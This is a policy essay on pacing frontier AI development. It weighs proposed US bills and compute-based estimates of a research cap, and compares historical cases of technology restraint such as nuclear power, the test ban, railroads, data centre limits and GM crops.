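In July, researchers at the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group accepts that the American lead over China is too short for such a slowdown. Lifland, one of the researchers, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

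An American pause could therefore last only months without a treaty, and compliance with one would be hard to verify. The superpowers could detect each other's atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad, but a satellite picture of a data center does not show what its chips are computing. Leicht separately objects that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder.

People who put competition with China first may think even a few months is too much to give up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the lead in computing power matters more, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Rushing can also waste time. OpenAI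 has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release.

Parrack's figures allow a rough test of the 15 percent cap. They imply that research speed rises with about the square root of computing power. Suppose an American company has 350 units of computing power, a Chinese company has 100, and both would normally spend 64 percent on capability research. The cap would leave the American company 52.5 units for research, while its rival would still use 64. The American company would work about 10 percent slower than its rival and lose about five weeks of its lead each year, whereas without the cap its lead would grow.

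Parrack's first objection to his own argument is that China might pool its computing power. Three such Chinese companies would together have 192 units for research. The capped American company would work at about half their speed and lose a six-month lead in about a year. The cap's effect on the American lead looks tolerable only if China's companies stay divided and export controls keep working.

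Others reject a slowdown for reasons unrelated to China. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe, and that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so the news did not frighten investors. But the delay was six weeks long and research continued during it, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real pause.

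Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors do not, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that. This argument doesn't depend on how far ahead the company is, but stopping would do less good if American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, because a competitor could soon replace the one that stopped.

### The bills before Congress

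In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A law would take the decision away from the companies and bind them all at once. By early December, Congress had several proposals but had passed none. The next table draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

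| Proposal | Limits on pace | Conditions | Power to prohibit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Revised House bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | None directly | Approval before release | Government can refuse approval | Senate bill, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator may limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as computing power | Government safety standards and evaluators inside companies | Government can block release | Discussion draft |
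| Superintelligence ban | Pause on advanced AI | Not the main approach | Bans superintelligence | Senate and House proposal, not passed |

Of the first three, only the SAFE AI Act deals with pace directly. Its wording seems broad enough to allow either a research cap or a waiting period. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight," and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. But the draft would allow these limits, not require them, so its effect on pace would depend on the officials in charge.

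The MONITOR Act might slow sales more than research. If a company needs approval only to release a model, it can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the superintelligence ban. According to Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. In September, senators did not expect the ban or two rival AI bills to advance soon, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

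The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three regulatory bills with formal support from both parties, though just one of its three sponsors is a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous work. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the act would not apply until July 2028. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to automate coding completely at around that time.

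### What public pressure has changed

The clearest change in Congress concerns whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter published by ARI (2026). By December, none of the three regulatory bills overrode stronger state laws. Amodei had also opposed broad pre-emption and the use of a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

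The coalition also asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The SAFE AI Act would set such standards, but Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not. The White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Public pressure has not yet produced a federal law that limits the pace of AI research. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published only an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). They published a discussion draft about two weeks later.

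Polls don't show that public opinion is the obstacle to slowing AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Guardrails don't necessarily slow development, but a separate poll for the publication Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. Voters cannot act on this preference directly, because no town council or referendum decides whether a company may start a training run.

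The public's influence is also hard to separate from that of the summer's incidents, which alarmed legislators and company heads as well as voters. AI companies' employees may have more bargaining power than the public, since a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always took more interest in that practice.

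## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the seven cases. Nuclear power has three rows, and the limits in Singapore and Ireland have two, because similar disputes ended differently in different places.

| Case | Who could refuse | What critics or officials asked for | Could developers meet it? | Could the activity move? | Was a rival bound? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
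| American railroads | State legislatures, then Congress | Lower and fairer rates | Yes, at lower profit | New lines could, existing track could not | No close rival | Change in cost, perhaps slower growth after 1906 |
| Nuclear tests | Both superpowers, and the US Senate | An end to fallout | Yes | Easily, underground | Yes | Change in form, with a ceiling on the largest explosions |
| Genetic engineering in Cambridge | City council | Safer laboratories | Mostly | Researchers could, firms less easily | No close rival | Local delay of up to seven months, and a ban on the riskiest work |
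| Nuclear power in California | State government | A proven way to dispose of waste | No | Utilities could use other fuels | No close rival | Ceiling, mostly on plants that weak demand would have stopped anyway |
| Nuclear power in Sweden | Cabinet and parliament | A waste plan, later a limit on reactors | Yes | Hardly | No close rival | Delay, then a ceiling of twelve reactors |
| Nuclear power in France | National government | Cancellation | No | To other sites | No close rival | One prominent plant canceled, little effect on pace |
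| Data centers in Singapore | National government | Efficient, cleaner sites within a quota | Yes, but few won a place | Easily, to Johor | No | Lower growth at home, change in place |
| Data centers in Ireland | Regulator and grid companies | Spare grid capacity, later new generators | Rarely around Dublin until 2025 | To other countries | No | Lower growth rate from 2023 |
| American data centers | Towns, counties and states | Anything from a fee to a ban | Often | Easily between towns | No | Mostly change in place and cost so far |
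| Frontier AI | The companies, and Congress if it acts | Slower research and safety checks | Depends on the proposal | To other companies or China | No | Short delay at one company |

Ireland and Singapore are the clearest cases of a slowdown. In each, one national authority controlled how much anyone could connect or build across the country. Sweden also set a national limit, but that limit, twelve reactors, was only one fewer than parliament had approved in 1975. None of the cases provides clear evidence that a technology grew more slowly worldwide, although nuclear power may have.

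### Power to refuse

Bargaining theory predicts that people win terms when they can block a project or delay it for a long time, and most of the cases fit. Wisconsin's farmers and their allies got rate limits by electing a new government. In Cambridge, a council that had already stopped the research once set safety rules. California's campaigners won a waste law after they put a stricter one on the ballot. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the test ban in the Senate, won a promise of more underground tests. The protesters, who had no such power, did not get the complete ban many of them wanted.

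Within France, protest failed at Creys-Malville and succeeded at Plogoff, where a presidential candidate took up the cause. But EDF had already started building at Creys-Malville and not at Plogoff, so the Plogoff plant was also cheaper to cancel.

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, fits less well. The city had little power left to refuse its data centers, but it still won $20 million by offering an exemption from its coming zoning rules. The simple bargaining model included only the trouble a town can cause, so it left out favors like this one.

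A fair test has to identify who has power before the result is known, because afterward it is easy to decide that whoever won must have had it. In 1976, anyone could have looked up what the Cambridge council was allowed to do. The test ban is weaker support for the prediction because nobody could have known in advance how much fallout protests would sway Kennedy.

### Terms that developers can meet

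The cases mostly fit the prediction that developers accept terms they can meet and fight or avoid the rest. Biogen agreed to inspections, and Swedish utilities produced a waste plan. Californian utilities, which could not build a national waste repository, sued. Wisconsin's railroads fall between these examples because they could obey the rate law but fought it in court and in the legislature until the state repealed it.

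The settlements that met the least resistance also tended to slow growth the least. The superpowers kept the test ban for decades partly because they gave up little by doing so, and the railroads tolerated the 1887 commerce act, which may even have raised their profits.

Singapore appears to break this pattern, because developers competed eagerly for terms that held back building. The explanation is that the quota mainly hurt the applicants that lost. A company that wins 50 megawatts has no reason to complain that the government turned down the others. A government's agreement with the winning developers is therefore little evidence of a cap's effect, since the cap stops projects by companies that have no agreement.

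### Other places to build

Developers with few alternative sites should face tougher terms and move less often. Biogen, which wanted to be near Harvard or MIT, accepted Cambridge's rules and stayed. But a developer negotiating with an American town can usually find another town, and six of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists studied gave the developer tax relief.

In Singapore, however, tough terms and heavy displacement occurred together. Many developers built in Johor instead, but others still competed for places in Singapore on strict terms, so for at least some of their work a site there must have been worth more to them than one in Johor. The prediction wrongly combined how much a government can demand, which depends on the developers who most want to be there, with how much building moves away, which depends on the other developers.

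Developers also lose bargaining power as more places turn them away. When New York paused permits for one year in July 2026, AI's supporters feared the move would embolden Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.

Research may be harder to move than buildings. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually does not reappear in another country. If so, a government could slow AI research more easily than data centers. But AI Impacts acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can send it abroad. China also has its own AI companies, so it could catch up without any American researchers moving there.

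### Unrestrained rivals

The evidence is weakest for the prediction that governments won't keep burdensome limits while a close rival has none, because most of the cases had no such rival. The test ban fits the prediction, since it bound both superpowers, but it is weak support because neither gave up much. Frontier AI also fits so far, because Congress has proposed limits on the pace of research but passed none.

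American data centers count against the prediction, at least for now, because the federal government has left local vetoes in place despite its rivalry with China. It may not have needed to remove them, because developers can still build elsewhere. A stronger test would come if local limits began to hold back total construction nationwide.

A government that wants to bind a rival must also offer terms the rival could accept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. By 1963 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and the test ban let it keep developing them. An AI treaty that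 froze each country's capabilities at their present level would leave China behind, so China might reject it for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

### When a change of form becomes a slowdown

The test ban barely slowed work on new warheads, because underground tests could replace most of the banned ones. But it helped end the largest explosions, which underground tests could not replace. AI Impacts suggests that test bans kept bombs from becoming more powerful, though more accurate missiles had also made the biggest bombs less useful.

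When people have a substitute that does the same job at a similar cost, a limit therefore changes only the form of an activity. It slows the activity when there is no substitute, or when the substitute is much worse or scarce. Johor was a good substitute for much of what Singapore refused. If Johor and its neighbors start refusing too, the same quota in Singapore will have a larger effect on the region.

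Whether a case counts as a slowdown also depends on the place and the quantity being measured. Ireland's limit caused a slowdown in Ireland but was hardly noticeable worldwide. After the 1963 treaty, fallout dropped steeply while the number of nuclear warheads grew, so the treaty helped people who feared strontium-90 but did little for those who feared nuclear war.

A slowdown may take years to appear, because most limits spare projects already under way. Davis and Olson mapped 720 American data center sites in October 2026, of which 181 were under construction and 539 only planned. Local pauses mostly affect the planned sites, which make up three-quarters of the total, but developers would never have built some of them anyway.

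A temporary limit can also do lasting harm to a technology that gets cheaper as companies gain experience. If its cost falls by 20 percent each time the total amount built doubles, three doublings reduce it to about 51 percent of the original cost. If a limit allows only one doubling in the same period, the cost is still 80 percent of the original, over 50 percent higher than it would have been without the limit. Buyers may then choose something else even after the limit ends.

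AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulation and public opposition slowed nuclear power from about 1970 by reducing the number of plants and so the chance to learn from building them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. American costs rose steeply while utilities were still building many reactors, and France's costs also rose, though more slowly, despite its long series of similar plants. AI Impacts is also unsure how far limits on using AI would slow its development, because a company might build dangerous systems without selling many of them.

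### How a condition becomes a halt

A condition effectively halts development if the developer cannot meet it alone. Only the federal government could meet California's waste condition, whereas Swedish utilities could meet theirs by writing a plan.

The official who judges whether a developer has met a condition can turn that condition into a halt by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Regulators have good reason to do this. AI Impacts points out that they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and are not held responsible for the benefits lost when they refuse. Sweden's ministers had the opposite incentive, because many of them wanted the reactors. An auditor who had to approve a powerful AI model would probably be more like the cautious regulator, unless the auditor depended on the AI company for future work.

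The cases also differ in what happens if nobody reaches a decision. California's law blocks new plants until officials make a finding, so the halt continues if they do nothing. Most American data center moratoriums expire unless a council renews them. A 60-day wait before an AI company could use a new model in its research would also end on its own, but a rule requiring a convincing safety case would keep the model out of use for as long as the auditors had doubts.

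Rules can also gradually stop a technology, if each new one adds to the cost until nobody wants to build. American safety oversight made reactors more expensive to build, though probably by less than the tenfold increase AI Impacts estimates. Safety rules explain only part of the construction cost increases that researchers have studied in detail.

### Resistance as a signal

Judging protest only by how much it slows a technology leaves out what developers may learn from it. *Resistance to New Technology* (Bauer, 1995) collects studies of nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, mostly in Europe after 1945. Its main argument is that resistance is a constructive force that shapes a technology. In a review titled *Appeasing the Luddites*, Welsh found the collection uneven but welcomed its comparison of nuclear power with biotechnology.

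Bauer's opening chapter compares resistance to acute pain. Pain makes a person notice that something is wrong, focus on it and change what they are doing. Similarly, protest can alert developers to a problem they have missed and lead them to redesign a project so that it can continue.

Cambridge fits this comparison well because residents' worries about old sewers led Biogen to agree to sterilize its waste, and the company opened its plant. The comparison works less well for people who don't want the project to continue, such as those who expect advanced AI to escape human control and so don't want to make the industry more durable. Public alarm can also be too strong or too weak for the danger, just as pain can be a poor guide to how serious an injury is.

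Bauer lists several effects that protest can have without stopping a technology, including delay, relocation, stricter safety standards and lower expectations. In 1990, the nuclear industry forecast that it would produce less than a quarter of the power in 2000 that it had forecast in 1977. Some of that fall was due to weak demand, and Bauer warns that separating the effect of protest from other causes takes detailed study of each case.

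The book also helps explain why opponents of AI so often fight data centers. Bauer found resistance strongest against nuclear power and weakest against computers. A reactor is large and visible, and the public can only accept or reject it. People can decide task by task whether to use a computer, which spreads their objections over many small choices. AI software also allows many small choices, but a town makes a single decision about a data center, much as it would about a reactor.

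### Technologies that societies passed up

AI Impacts also looked for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue, or pursued slowly. Besides nuclear power, it examined two others:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, but scientists and activists have prevented most research.
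- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

In both cases, much of the restraint came from social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have lost its standing among doctors as well as paying fines. Norms are probably easier to establish early, while a field is small, but AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

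The two examples are also less like AI than their size suggests. Almost everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet, so no company could keep most of the value, and few had reason to fight for the technology. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

### Estimates of what protest achieved

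In *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, Harrison asked what opponents of AI could learn from the European campaign against genetically modified crops. Harrison also wrote six shorter case studies, estimating how much protest raised the chance of particular decisions. An estimate of 30 percentage points would mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of a decision from 40 to 70 percent.

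| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's pause on approving modified crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
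| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's change of policy | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs | 1–10 |

The numbers are Harrison's own judgments, based on a few hours of reading for each case. Harrison had taken part in AI protests and tried to allow for any bias. The first version assumed that each decision had been certain once people protested. After a reader objected that something can happen without having been certain, Harrison changed the definition to compare the chances of each decision with and without protest.

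The order of the estimates is more informative than their exact size. Harrison gives protest more credit for stopping a university experiment than for persuading a country to give up nuclear weapons, and even less for changing an international agreement on CFCs. Bargaining theory would suggest roughly this order, since a university has less at stake than a government and a treaty needs the consent of many parties. But Harrison looked for cases where protesters had succeeded, so the list cannot show how often protest works.

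### Modified crops as an outside check

We can also test the four predictions against a case outside the seven, Europe's pause on genetically modified crops. Public opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and by then governments had in effect stopped approving new ones. No disaster involving the crops had occurred, but Harrison thinks the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease helped set off the protests.

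European opponents of modified crops had access to people who could refuse them, because national governments took part in approvals and Green parties belonged to the governing coalitions in France and Germany. Companies could not satisfy a general pause by changing their seeds, so they lobbied. Europe stopped most growing at home but had much less effect on the technology worldwide, as the crops spread elsewhere. When Harrison wrote, Europe grew about 100,000 hectares of them and the United States more than 70 million, and Europe was importing modified crops.

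The pause seems to count against the prediction about rivals, because Europe held back while American farmers went ahead. One answer is that European governments did not think they needed the crops, so the technology was not strategic to them. That may be true, but if researchers call a technology unstrategic only after governments have restrained it, no case of restraint could count against the prediction. A fair test would need evidence from before the pause of how important governments thought modified crops were.

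### Whether the backlash against AI will fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that opponents of new technology have rarely won. In the 1470s a Venetian monk who copied manuscripts for a living asked the city's ruler to act against printing, and the ruler ignored him. In the 1810s the Luddites, skilled English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their trade. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine breaking punishable by death.

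Transformer attributes these defeats to the number of people who gained from the new technology. New machines hurt a small group of skilled workers but gave everyone else cheaper cloth, and printing hurt scribes but gave readers cheaper books. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, clients will gain even as young lawyers lose work. The article acknowledges that AI threatens more people than those machines did, and that lawyers, doctors and other professionals have far more political influence than textile workers had. It still predicts that their resistance will be "ultimately fruitless."

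The article counts protest as a success only if it prevented a technology from spreading, or if workers managed to "entirely block" it in the long run. By that standard, the test ban, Ireland's grid rules and Cambridge's laboratory rules all failed. If delay counts, even the Luddites had some success, since Bauer notes that their struggle held back textile machinery in part of northern England. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) also counts the Luddites among history's futile protesters, but adds that public protest helped to slow nuclear power.

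But a lower standard can make success too easy. If a developer installs quieter fans, a town that wanted less noise has succeeded, while someone who fears that AI will take their job or escape human control has gained almost nothing. Whether a backlash has failed depends on what its members wanted, and opponents of AI want very different things.

Its argument about winners and losers also applies poorly to disputes over a single site. Cheaper computing may benefit millions of people, but they don't vote in the town where a company wants to build, so a small group of losers can win there even when most of the country gains. The Luddites, by contrast, had no council that could refuse a machine, and Parliament firmly opposed them.

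### The railroad objection

A reader of Harrison's case studies objected that AI is more like the railroads than the technologies that governments restrained, because companies would spend enormous sums to defend it and officials see it as unusually important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that the restrained industries had also been powerful. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003, and a German law extending the lives of nuclear plants was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit before the government reversed the policy.

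The objection is still strong for geoengineering and challenge trials, which no rich industry was trying to expand. AI resembles the railroads in that both attracted huge private investment and official support. AI could still face limits, as American legislatures regulated railroad rates for decades while the network kept growing. If the analogy holds, limits on AI would most likely concern prices and companies' conduct, and would have less effect on how much gets built.

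The analogy is weakest for frontier AI research. The Grangers wanted more and cheaper rail service, while supporters of pacing want slower progress. The danger from AI may also depend less on the number of systems. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. A limit on AI could therefore fail even if it stopped nine out of ten dangerous systems, whereas preventing that share of unfair railroad rates would have been a great success.

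### Limits of the comparison

The table's ten cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations are missing. The cases are also not independent, because the same companies build data centers in Ireland and the United States, and campaigners learn from earlier disputes. Bauer thinks resistance to nuclear power shaped later resistance to other technologies.

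The choice of cases also affects the answer. Most of the seven were included because a dispute led to terms of some kind, which leaves out technologies that nobody challenged and protests that won nothing. Harrison found grounds for hope after choosing successful cases, while Transformer, which chose mostly failures, found few. Hindsight adds another bias, because a technology that governments abandoned may later seem unnecessary and so not be counted as strategic.

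Several causes affected growth in every case. A financial panic hit the railroads just as the Granger laws took effect, and electricity demand weakened just as California restricted reactors. If limits tend to arrive near the peak of a boom, when public anger is greatest, growth will often slow afterward whether or not the limits work.

Differences between cases can still be useful. Hatz found that researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons learn partly by working out which nuclear policies would not carry over. For example, AI training is much harder to detect from abroad than an atmospheric explosion, so an AI treaty would need inspections or monitoring equipment that the 1963 test ban did not require.

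The data center and frontier AI cases are also unfinished. Ireland's limit took about two years to affect its figures, and American moratoriums peaked only in the summer of 2026.
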